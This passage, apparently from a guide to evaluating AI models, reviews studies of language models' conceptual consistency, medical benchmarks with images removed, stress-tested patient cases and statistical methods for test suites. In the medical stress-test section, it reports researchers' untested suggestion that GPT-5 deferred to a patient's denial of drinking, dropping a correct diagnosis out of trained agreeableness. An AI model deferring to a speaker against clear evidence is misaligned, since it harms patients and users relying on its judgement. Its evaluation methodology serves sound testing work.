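Not all of these errors are misunderstandings of the concept. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but one task was to fill a 3×3 payoff table with numbers that are all different and give it an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (ones where nobody can gain without someone else losing). A student who understood Pareto optimality could easily make a mistake on this task. For the biases, the models had to agree with the majority of three psychologists on whether the writer of a Reddit post showed,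 say, the spotlight effect, and the psychologists could disagree with each other.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. Both points are fair, because Mancoridis and colleagues show selected mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but don't measure how often people would fail the same tasks. The reply also objects that doubling inflates the rates. It then halves all three columns, although the paper had doubled only the first, so its figure of 20% for generation and editing should be 40%. Even with the lower figures, the reply's author took the results as some evidence that language models generalise badly.

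Another of the study's tests needs no human baseline. Each model generated examples and non-examples of a concept, then classified them in a separate query. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent 32% of the time, compared with 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out reasoning before it answers. In a broader version, models wrote new questions, answered them correctly or with a deliberate error, and then graded the answers. In that test, however, o3-mini's grade differed from the expected grade in 33% of cases.

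In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) extended the self-agreement tests to 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They corrected each agreement rate C for the rate p expected from guessing, using (C − p)/(1 − p), so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.89 for valid examples, 0.67 for invalid ones and 0.78 for the two together. The nine models in the earlier study also averaged 0.78 on this scale. The comparison is rough because the concepts and prompts differ, but it doesn't show much progress.

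In one of the new tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 with a standard error of 0.16, which is no better than guessing. The model could have failed at either step, since one of the other options in the rewritten question might still be correct.

A model can also give consistent answers that are wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' self-consistency with how often they repeated clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The models averaged 90% on MedQA, a benchmark based on medical exams. After controlling for MedQA scores, the more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes (p = 0.036). This correlation is across only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66).

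### Medical questions with the image removed

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that do well on medical questions with images need the images. Most of the tests used multiple-choice questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. The researchers also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer from the text alone. The table shows accuracy with and without the image for five of the models. Guessing would score 20% on the selected questions.

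| Model | NEJM, with / without | JAMA, with / without | Selected questions, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% / 67.6% | 86.6% / 82.9% | 66.3% / 37.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9% / 67.0% | 84.8% / 82.7% | 61.7% / 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 65.0% | 84.8% / 74.9% | 67.4% / 37.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9% / 66.5% | 80.5% / 78.4% | 58.9% / 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% / 37.3% | 69.9% / 68.9% | 46.3% / 3.4% |

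On JAMA, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score about the same with the image but almost eight points apart without it. Three clinicians rated the JAMA questions as mostly solvable from the text, so the high scores without images reflect the benchmark more than the models. A good doctor would also get many of the questions right without seeing the images.

The selected questions are more revealing, because many contain little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Gu and colleagues found part of the explanation by replacing the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20.0%. The original options must have helped it, perhaps because it had memorised the question or because the way people choose plausible wrong answers reveals the right one. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%,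 since unrelated options are easy to rule out.

The prompt also called for guessing, since it allowed only an option as a reply, and GPT-4o's 3.4% reflects its frequent refusals. A hospital would prefer a refusal to a diagnosis from a missing image, but a test of this should offer a way to decline. The paper's combined "robustness score" adds another problem, because one component penalises a model for losing accuracy without images and another penalises it for keeping accuracy above chance.

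Changing the order of the options had less effect than the paper's summary suggests. GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 32.0% without the image, a change of ten questions out of 175, but rose from 66.3% to 70.9% with it, a change of eight. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports a far larger effect for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, whose score on 200 MedQA questions dropped from 76.5% to 32.0% after a shuffle. A fall almost to the 25% expected from guessing calls for a check of the scoring, because a program that failed to update the correct answer's letter would produce a similar result. The larger GPT-4o's score barely changed in the test by Gu and colleagues when it had the image.

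For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They interpret this as reliance on learned pairs of images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may be harder. In one of their examples, the original answer was a Chiari malformation and the new image was supposed to show a cerebral aneurysm, but all five models answered "Paget disease". This favours the explanation that the new images are harder, because a model repeating a memorised pair would have given the original answer.

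#### Inspecting the reasoning

Gu and colleagues also read the models' explanations. Some correct answers came with descriptions of features that were not in the image, and some explanations were careful but started from a misreading. The paper gives examples but doesn't report how often these problems occurred. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini.

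*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measures how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by deleting one sentence at a time. For GPT-5.4 and other general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the sentences proved necessary, on tasks that included MedQA. Models trained specifically to reason depended on their steps more. A deleted sentence may repeat something said elsewhere, so a low figure doesn't prove that the answers are independent of the reasoning. Still, a fluent explanation doesn't show that a model has handled a concept. In Kale and Bajwa's audit, a model could describe a collapsed lung correctly and still fail to detect one.

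### Patients who tell their story badly

Exam questions present symptoms in medical terms and in order, which few patients do. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, had senior clinicians write 240 new cases, each with a clean version and a harder one. There were 40 cases for each of six changes:

- adding 30–50% irrelevant detail
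- replacing medical terms with everyday language
- making the patient's account contradict the findings
- adding strong emotion
- telling events out of order
- changing the patient's sex, age or place of residence

They tested seven models between December 2025 and January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers, and its scores on a sample agreed well with two clinicians' scores (weighted κ of 0.78 to 0.86). The flip rate in the table is the share of cases a model got right in the clean version that it got wrong in the harder one.

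| Model | Contradictions: correct, clean / harder (of 40) | Flip rate, contradictions | Flip rate, everyday language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 / 29 | 27.3% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek | 34 / 38 | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 / 35 | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 / 34 | 15.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed to 4 bits | 38 / 37 | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 / 26 | 27.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, medically fine-tuned | 28 / 20 | 50.0% | 29.4% |

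The four large models handled everyday language well, each changing only two of 39 correct answers. They did worse with contradictions. In one case, GPT-5 dropped a correct diagnosis of alcoholic liver disease when the patient denied drinking, despite clear laboratory results. Shen and colleagues suggest that training for agreeableness made it defer to patients, but they did not test this. The flip rate does not count improvements. GPT-5 got nine contradiction cases wrong that it had previously got right, but got five right that it had previously got wrong, a difference that chance could easily produce. DeepSeek did better on the harder versions than on the clean ones.

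#### Medical fine-tuning

The fine-tuned model is Qwen3-8B with further training on medical dialogues and exam questions. It had higher flip rates than the original on both tests. It also extracted noticeably different information in 13 of the 40 pairs that changed the patient's background, compared with 6 for the original.

All three differences are in the same direction, but each is uncertain. The paper's p-value of 0.00049 for contradictions compares the fine-tuned model with DeepSeek, not with the original Qwen3-8B. A simple comparison of 14 flips in 28 cases with 9 in 33 gives p ≈ 0.07, and so does the comparison of 13 pairs with 6. The background pairs also change more than the patient's background. In one, a 45-year-old male engineer with a crushing sensation in his chest becomes a 68-year-old female cleaner who first complains at length about itchy feet. Results from one model and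 one mix of training data can't show that medical fine-tuning does harm in general, but they are another reason to rerun concept suites after any retraining.

#### Measurements and medical analogies

Shen and colleagues describe their results in terms of liver disease. Their main measure, the "metabolic index", is meant to reward replies that extract the right facts concisely:

MI = recall × purity / log₁₀(tokens + 1).

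Recall is the share of the relevant facts that the model reports, and purity is the share of its reported facts that are relevant. Neither can exceed 1, so the index can be at most 1/log₁₀ 2, or about 3.3, even for a single-token reply. The paper reports averages as high as 6.14, so either the formula or the calculation must be wrong, and the large differences in the index between models are hard to interpret.

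Shen and colleagues also use the index to compare the compressed model to advanced cirrhosis, in which liver enzymes in the blood can look normal because too few cells remain to release them. They argue that the model's low flip rate is similarly deceptive because the model has lost the ability to make judgements. Yet it got 37 of the 40 harder contradiction cases right. They also measure its decline against Qwen3-Max, a different model, when they should have used uncompressed Qwen3-32B. Their warning about low flip rates is still sound, because a flip rate, like SeFaR's failure rate, covers only cases the model first got right. A tester should therefore report accuracy next to it.

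### Evidence from newer models

Better models could plausibly close many of these gaps. On the questions Gu and colleagues selected as impossible to answer without the image, GPT-4o answered 46.3% correctly when given the image and GPT-5 answered 66.3%, a difference the team accepts as a real gain in ability. In the potemkin study, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, contradicted its own examples 2% of the time, compared with 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that reasoning also helps models handle altered false-belief stories, although part of its analysis uses other researchers' results for older models.

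Some weaknesses remained in models from later in 2025 and 2026. *MIRAGE* (2026) repeated the image-removal test with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on six benchmarks. When the images were removed without notice, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and more on the medical benchmarks. Better models may not lower this figure, since they may also guess better from the text, so lowering it requires questions that are harder to answer without the image.

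*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) disrupted long scientific conversations, for example by confusing correlation with causation or by appealing to authority. Claude Opus 5 lost between 2 and 61 percentage points, depending on the disruption and the measure.

Several of the models in these studies already have successors, and readers should not treat a failure rate measured on GPT-4o or GPT-5 as a fact about language models in general. Running an existing text suite on a new model takes little work, so a team can repeat the test for each version it considers using and record the exact version and date. Each run on a hosted model sends the questions to the model's developer, so the team should keep some cases back for later versions.

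## Checking, sizing and scoring a test suite

Suppose the invented company photographs 60 volunteers in wheelchairs, each at a different, randomly chosen spot, and its detector misses 33 of them, a failure rate of 55%. Before acting on this figure, the company should check that the images test recognition of wheelchair users and not something else, such as vision in poor light. It should also estimate how much the figure might change with another 60 images.

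### Construct validity

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers presenting these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured it. These percentages are approximate, because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately.

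Bean and colleagues advise testers to measure the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon". Their example is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems for testing reasoning. A model can reason correctly and still make an arithmetic mistake, so they suggest letting it answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates. Output formats can also cause failures, and about a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required a structured format such as JSON.

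A suite can also cover too little of its concept. The AIME maths competition bans calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers. A good score on it does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers. A wheelchair suite with only manual wheelchairs would have the same fault.

A further check needs results from several models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two properties of good measures. Tests of the same ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If the company also built a suite of generated wheelchair images, detectors that did well on the photographs should do well there too. If the detectors' ranking on the photographs matched their ranking on a set of blurred images, the photographs might mainly measure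 tolerance of poor image quality.

### Independent labels

The person who made a case knows what it should show, so other people need to label it without seeing the intended answer or the model's. Raw agreement between them can mislead when one answer is very common. Testers therefore often report kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people each answer "wheelchair user visible" for 90% of the images and agree on 95% of them. By chance they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so κ is only 0.72.

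For HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues reported inter-annotator agreement of κ = 0.93. At least four of the five annotators confirmed the intended label in all but 22 of the 3,901 cases. The team dropped those 22 and every other case from the same templates, because dropping only the 22 would have left some target groups with fewer cases than others.

Other teams have repaired or kept disputed cases. *Hatemoji* (2021), a similar suite for hate expressed with emoji, had three annotators label 3,930 cases. The researchers reviewed 289 that caused disagreement or seemed unrealistic, and interviewed the annotators to separate bad cases from labelling mistakes. They then replaced 119 cases and had the new ones labelled. *Multilingual HateCheck* had more disagreement and excluded nothing, but it marks the disputed cases so that users can filter them. A tester can then report the failure rate with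 and without them. If the two rates differ greatly, the result depends on labels that people disagree about.

### A human baseline

A human baseline measures how well people do on the model's task, given the same images at the same resolution and the same question. Labellers, by contrast, can zoom in and take their time. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline.

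If people miss only one or two of the 60 wheelchair users, the detector's 33 misses are not due to unclear images, but if people miss 20, many of those users were probably too far away or too dark to see. The human baseline also helps set a realistic target. In the Thessaloniki X-ray study, experienced doctors found only about 65% of the collapsed lungs, so requiring a model to find all of them on such images would make little sense. The participants need the right expertise, since a baseline from students would make a medical model look better than it is.

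### Reviewing generated and edited images

Generated cases need closer checking, particularly when a program has searched for failures. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) started with generated images that a classifier recognised and altered them until the classifier gave a different answer. Two assessors from a pool of 364 then judged each resulting image. The table shows the results for large alterations to a diffusion model's images. An image counts as valid if both assessors assigned it to some class in the task, and as a genuine failure if it also still showed the original class.

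| Task | Apparent failures | Valid images | Genuine failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Nearly all the teddy-bear images were valid, but only about half of the apparent failures were real. In many of the others, the classifier's new answer may have been correct. Maryam and colleagues did not use automatic validity checks, because these only test whether an image resembles the training data, not whether it still shows the right object.

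Invalid images distort the results more as models improve. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites an earlier finding that generated failures are more likely to be invalid for a good system than for a poor one. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 generated images are invalid and always count as failures. If a detector fails on 40% of the 950 valid images, it has 380 genuine failures, and 12% of all its failures are invalid. If it fails on only 2% of them, it has 19 genuine failures, and 72% of all its failures are invalid.

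Reviewers should check every case, or a random sample, without knowing which ones the model failed. If they check only the failures, they remove the invalid cases the model failed but keep the invalid cases it passed, which makes the failure rate too low.

Realism also needs a standard of comparison. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, used six programs to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear-day driving photographs. Three vision-language models judged whether the new conditions looked real and whether the rest of the scene was unchanged. They accepted 94.8% of the edits from the best program, Alibaba's Qwen Image Edit Plus, and 26.3% from the better of two older, rule-based libraries.

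The judges also saw real photographs, and accepted only 93.3% of those taken in rain and 91.7% of those in snow. An acceptance rate of 93% for edited rain is therefore about as high as this method is likely to give. The comparison is not exact, because the judges of real photographs did not have to decide whether the scene had changed. An editor may also add heavier, more obvious rain than many real photographs show.

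The reasons for rejection also differed. For one of the older libraries, 97.5% of rejections were only because the effect looked artificial. For Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, most were only because the edit had altered the scene. That is the worse fault in a concept suite, since an editor that adds rain might also remove the wheelchair. Ruck and colleagues did not compare the verdicts with human ones, so the company should have staff check a sample.

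### Control cases

A realistic image can still be difficult for reasons unrelated to the concept. *What's in Common?* (2025) reports that models generally did worse on synthetic images than on real ones, possibly because the synthetic scenes had unusual backgrounds and object sizes. If the detector misses a generated wheelchair user, the cause could be the wheelchair or the way the image was generated.

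A control case goes through the same editing but lacks the concept. The company could use the same generator to put a walking person in the same place on the same street. If the detector misses 50% of the generated wheelchair users and 8% of the generated walkers, the 42-point difference is a much better estimate of the wheelchair's effect than the 50%. If it misses 45% of the walkers, the generated images cause most of the misses. Real photographs need controls too, so the company should also photograph a walking person at each of its 60 spots.

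It should include some empty streets as well. A detector that always answers "pedestrian" would pass a suite containing only wheelchair users.

Testers can check the whole procedure in a similar way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method that compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise. The method also includes positive controls, which are comparisons with a known real difference. For the company, a positive control could be a detector trained without any wheelchair images. If that detector passed the suite, the suite would probably be too easy.

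### Intervals for a failure rate

Once the cases have passed these checks, the next question is how precise the 55% is. Let p̂ be the observed failure rate and n the number of cases. For a 95% interval, z = 1.96. The usual interval is p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a normal distribution. The Wilson interval works better for small suites:

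[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With 33 misses in 60 images, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 42% to 67%. The company can be confident that the detector has a serious problem with images like these, but not that it misses more than half of the wheelchair users in them. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so halving it would take about 240 images.

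*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several intervals on simulated results whose true accuracy was known. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval did well at every size tested.

The usual formula breaks down completely when a model has no failures. With p̂ = 0 its width is zero, as if 60 successes proved that the detector never fails. To find how high the true rate p could be, set the probability of no failures in 60 independent cases to 5%:

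(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 4.9%.

If a model passes all 60 test cases, its true failure rate could still be almost 5%, using a one-sided 95% upper bound. With no failures in 300 cases, the bound falls to 1%. Both bounds are approximately 3/n, where n is the number of cases. The upper end of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval for 60 cases is higher, at 6.0%, because that interval leaves only 2.5% above it instead of 5%.

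### Cases that are not independent

These calculations assume independent cases, but sentences made from one template tend to succeed or fail together. If each template has m cases and the correlation between cases from the same template is ρ, n cases carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 500 cases from 10 templates, m = 50. With ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 10.8, so the suite is worth about 46 independent cases. More words for the gaps hardly help, since even an unlimited number of cases from these 10 templates would be worth only 10/0.2 = 50. Writing 100 templates with five cases each would be worth about 278.

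Photographs can have the same problem. If the company had photographed six volunteers at ten spots each, a correlation of 0.2 between images of the same person would make the 60 images only as informative as about 21 independent ones. The interval would then run from roughly 35% to 74%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on real benchmarks by calculating clustered standard errors, which account for correlated results within a group. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so its questions gave only about as much precision as 1,030 independent questions would. For MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each translated into several languages, the ratio was 1.88.

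Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave accurate intervals at every size. Another common remedy is to resample the data many times and see how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent.

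A language model's repeated answers to the same question also form a group, so sixty questions asked ten times each do not count as 600 independent cases. Repetition still helps by averaging out randomness in the answers. In an example where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, Miller calculates that asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and that no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

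### Answers scored by a language model

A program can score the detector by comparing its answer with the label, but free-text answers need a person or another model as judge. A single judge's strictness affects every case it scores. In the weather study, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 75.9% of the edited images, GPT-4o accepted 72.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 43.8%. A team using only one of these judges could have reported any of these figures, and adding images would not have removed the differences between judges.

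In simplified form, the variance of a score is

σ²_case/n + σ²_judge/J,

where J is the number of judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that collecting more cases shrinks only the first term. Using more judges shrinks the second, but does not remove a bias that they all share.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) includes the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions in the error estimate. In applications to safety and political ideology, the corrected standard errors were roughly two to three times the usual ones. The usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of cases grew, because they narrowed around a figure that depended on the judge. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find which sources of variation matter most.

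### Comparing matched cases

Suppose the company retrains the detector without the photographs from the 60 spots, then tests the new version on them. It misses 12 wheelchair users and 5 walking people, a difference of 11.7 percentage points. If the two sets of images were unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference would run from just below zero to 24 points, so chance could explain the gap.

But the images are pairs with the same street, distance and light. The company can therefore look at what happened at each spot:

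| | Walker found | Walker missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Wheelchair user found** | 47 | 1 |
| **Wheelchair user missed** | 8 | 4 |

The 51 pairs with the same result for both people provide no evidence of a difference. Of the other nine, eight went against the wheelchair user. If the wheelchair made no difference, each of the nine would be equally likely to go against either person, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, would occur 3.9% of the time. This is the exact McNemar test, and the result is fairly good evidence that the new version still has more trouble with wheelchair users.

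Pairing helps because a difficult spot tends to affect both images. The variance of the difference between scores A and B is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), which is smaller the more the two scores rise and fall together. Miller recommends the same method for comparing two models on the same cases whenever individual results are available.

### Testing many concepts

At the 5% level, a test raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing is wrong. If the company tests 20 concepts independently and the detector handles them all acceptably, the chance of at least one false alarm is

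1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 concepts, each needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less to be flagged, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. Holm's method gives the same protection but can flag more concepts. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If two concepts have p-values of 0.001 and 0.0026 and the other 18 have large ones, Bonferroni flags only the first concept and Holm flags both.

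Both corrections make it harder to detect real weaknesses. Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 5% and each suite has 60 cases. Without correction, 7 failures are enough to flag a concept, but the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 10. A concept with a true failure rate of 15% has an 82% chance of reaching 7 failures, but only a 41% chance of reaching 10.

Rauba and colleagues avoid much of this correction by testing only a few plausible weaknesses. The company could also use the uncorrected test as a first screen and collect 60 new images for each flagged concept. A false alarm would have to occur twice, so the overall chance of one would again be about 5%, but the chance of confirming the real weakness would be 66%. This requires more images, though only for the flagged concepts.

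Comparing models raises the same issue, since six models form 15 pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects and concluded that claims about their ranking need pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

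### Setting a pass threshold

Before it sees the results, the company should decide how much failure it will accept. Otherwise, it may be tempted to choose a limit that the detector meets. SMIRK passed despite its weakness with partly hidden pedestrians because no limit covered them. A limit can be based on the harm a failure would cause or on the human baseline. It can also be relative, such as missing at most three percentage points more wheelchair users than walkers. To meet that limit, the whole interval for the difference should lie below three points. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough, because a very small suite would almost never show one.

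The company also needs a rule for deciding when the detector has met the limit. Suppose it wants to show that the failure rate is below 5%, with at most a 5% chance of passing a detector whose true rate is 5% or higher. The table shows how many misses the company can allow and how often a good detector, with a true rate of 2%, would pass.

| Cases in the suite | Most misses allowed | Chance that the good detector passes |
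|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 30% |
| 100 | 1 | 40% |
| 200 | 4 | 63% |
| 300 | 8 | 85% |

With 60 cases, the company would reject the good detector 70% of the time. It should therefore choose the limit and the size of the suite together.

Stricter failure limits require very large suites. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list the international safety levels for parts that operate only occasionally. The lowest level allows one failure in 10 uses, and the highest allows one in 10,000. Showing that a part meets the highest level would take about 30,000 independent cases without a failure. The limit for a whole braking system does not apply directly to its detector, because the system sees many frames and may have radar. But 300 images alone could not show that the system was safe.

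Each concept needs its own limit on the failure rate. If the detector fails on 2% of cases in 19 suites and on 55% in the wheelchair suite, its average failure rate over the 20 suites is 4.65%. The detector would pass a 5% limit on the average, which hides the failure just as held-out accuracy did. The same problem appears in HateCheck, where Google's Perspective was right on 76.6% of all cases but on only 3.8% of the harmless sentences that negate hate. Weighting all 29 functionalities equally only raises the average to 76.9%. Someone who needs a single verdict can require the model to pass every important suite.

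### Errors that more cases cannot remove

An interval covers only the luck of drawing these cases and not others of the same kind. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image datasets are seldom random samples of what a model will see, and that making them larger does not solve the problem. For a population of N images, they write the expected squared error of a test score as

E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ².

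Here σ² is the variance of the model's results across the population, and ρ is the correlation between whether an image enters the sample and whether the model gets it right. Unless the sample is random, the people choosing it may favour easy or hard images without knowing it, and nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone. Goldman and Tsotsos calculate that if ρ is about 0.1, testing on half of all possible images is no better than testing on a random sample of 100.

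That example exaggerates the problem for ordinary test sets and does not show how biased they are. By the paper's bound, ρ must be far below 0.1 when the sample is a tiny part of the population. For a sample of one image in a million, it is at most about 0.001. The central point still holds, because a larger sample chosen in the same way keeps the same bias. If volunteers come only on dry days, and the true failure rate over the whole year is ten points higher than on those days, 60,000 dry-day photographs would give a precise figure that was still ten points too low.

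Goldman and Tsotsos accept that some samples are close to random, such as all the X-rays that one hospital takes in a year, provided that the next year's are similar. The company could draw random images from its customers' cars. If wheelchair users are as rare in those images as in its own data, it would have to label about 12,000 images to find 60, and the result would apply only to those customers and conditions. The staged photographs are much cheaper and can show that the detector fails on people in plain view, but the company cannot use them to estimate how often the detector will fail on the road.

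## Interpreting a failure and acting on it

Suppose that people found nearly all of the 60 wheelchair users in the invented company's photographs, and that the detector found most of the people walking at the same spots. Unclear images then cannot explain why it missed 33 of the wheelchair users. The company can check three possible causes, starting with the cheapest:

1. The training data may contain too few examples. The company should count them, then train the detector on some new ones. If it then finds most wheelchair users in images it has not seen, examples were probably missing.
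2. The detector may rely on a shortcut. The company should compare matched images that differ only in the suspected cue, such as the same wheelchair user on and off a zebra crossing.
3. The model or its inputs may be unable to capture the concept. In that case more examples will barely help, and the company should try a different model or more detailed images.

More than one cause can apply. A detector that has seen few wheelchair users has also had little reason to stop relying on crossings.

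When nobody knows which cue to suspect, researchers can use a check that Schlegel and colleagues call a partial baseline, in which they train a classifier on only part of the input. In language inference, a model takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On several popular datasets, classifiers trained on only the second sentence performed nearly as well as the best models of the time. The company could cover every person in its images with a grey box, put similar boxes in the images without people, and test whether a new classifier can still predict the labels. Success would show that the surroundings predict the label, but not that the detector uses them, and the data could still contain shortcuts even if the new classifier failed.

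Logistic regression in the hospital study had the third kind of limit, because no amount of data would let it rate both very slow and very fast breathing as dangerous. The human baseline has already ruled out a limit in the invented detector's inputs.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, introduced a test that helps to separate gaps in the training data from limits of the model. The name comes from vaccination, because the model gets a small dose of the cases that defeat it. The tester scores the model on the original test set and on the stress cases, trains it briefly on a few stress cases kept aside for this purpose, and scores it on both sets again. There are three clear outcomes:

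- The model now does well on both sets. The original training data probably lacked such cases, and the model could easily learn them.
- Neither score changes. The model could not adapt, which suggests a weakness in the model itself.
- The original score falls, whether or not the stress score rises. The two sets conflict in some way, for example because their labels have different proportions or because one set contains a shortcut.

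Liu and colleagues applied this to stress tests from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018). Naik and colleagues had sorted a sample of one leading model's errors by apparent cause. Misleading word overlap between the sentences accounted for 29% of the errors and negation words for 13%. They then built six tests. Three add a statement that is always true, such as "and true is true", which does not change the correct answer.

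The table shows that model's accuracy on each test. It scored 74.2% on ordinary data, and guessing would score 33%. The last column gives inoculation results for two other models, ESIM and a decomposable attention model.

| Stress test | Change to the sentences | Accuracy | After inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second | 47.2% | Gap almost closed, original score kept |
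| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second | 39.5% | Gap almost closed, original score kept |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first | 48.2% | Little change in either score |
| Spelling errors | One word misspelt | 51.1% | Little change in either score |
| Numerical reasoning | New pairs containing quantities | 21.2% | Gap closed, original score much lower |
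| Antonyms | One word replaced by its opposite | 15.1% | Not informative |

ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of its original training data, to close over 90% of the gap between its original and stress scores on word overlap and negation. For spelling errors, Liu and colleagues also tried a version of ESIM that reads individual letters. It improved no more than the ordinary version, so the weakness did not come only from how the model represents words. The length result is weaker evidence because ESIM's initial gap was only 2.5%.

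ESIM also closed the gap on numerical reasoning with 100 examples, but it is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few. Liu and colleagues found a shortcut in the test itself, a set of three simple rules that scored over 80%. For example, 35% of the pairs had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same label.

Inoculation cannot diagnose the antonym failures, because the correct label in that test is always "contradiction" and the extra training would only teach a model to predict that label every time. Naik and colleagues instead looked for the antonym pairs in the training data. Of the pairs that two models both handled correctly, 89.8% appeared there in contradictory sentences, compared with 57.2% of the pairs that both got wrong. Missing examples therefore explain only some of the failures. In about 86% of all errors on this test, the models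 predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, which suggests that they also rely on word overlap.

Testers can also use the kind of mistake a model makes to correct their first guess about its cause. On the negation test, models wrongly answered that the sentences were unrelated more often than they wrongly answered "contradiction", the error one would expect from adding "not". The added words had made the two sentences less alike, which seems to have mattered more than the negation.

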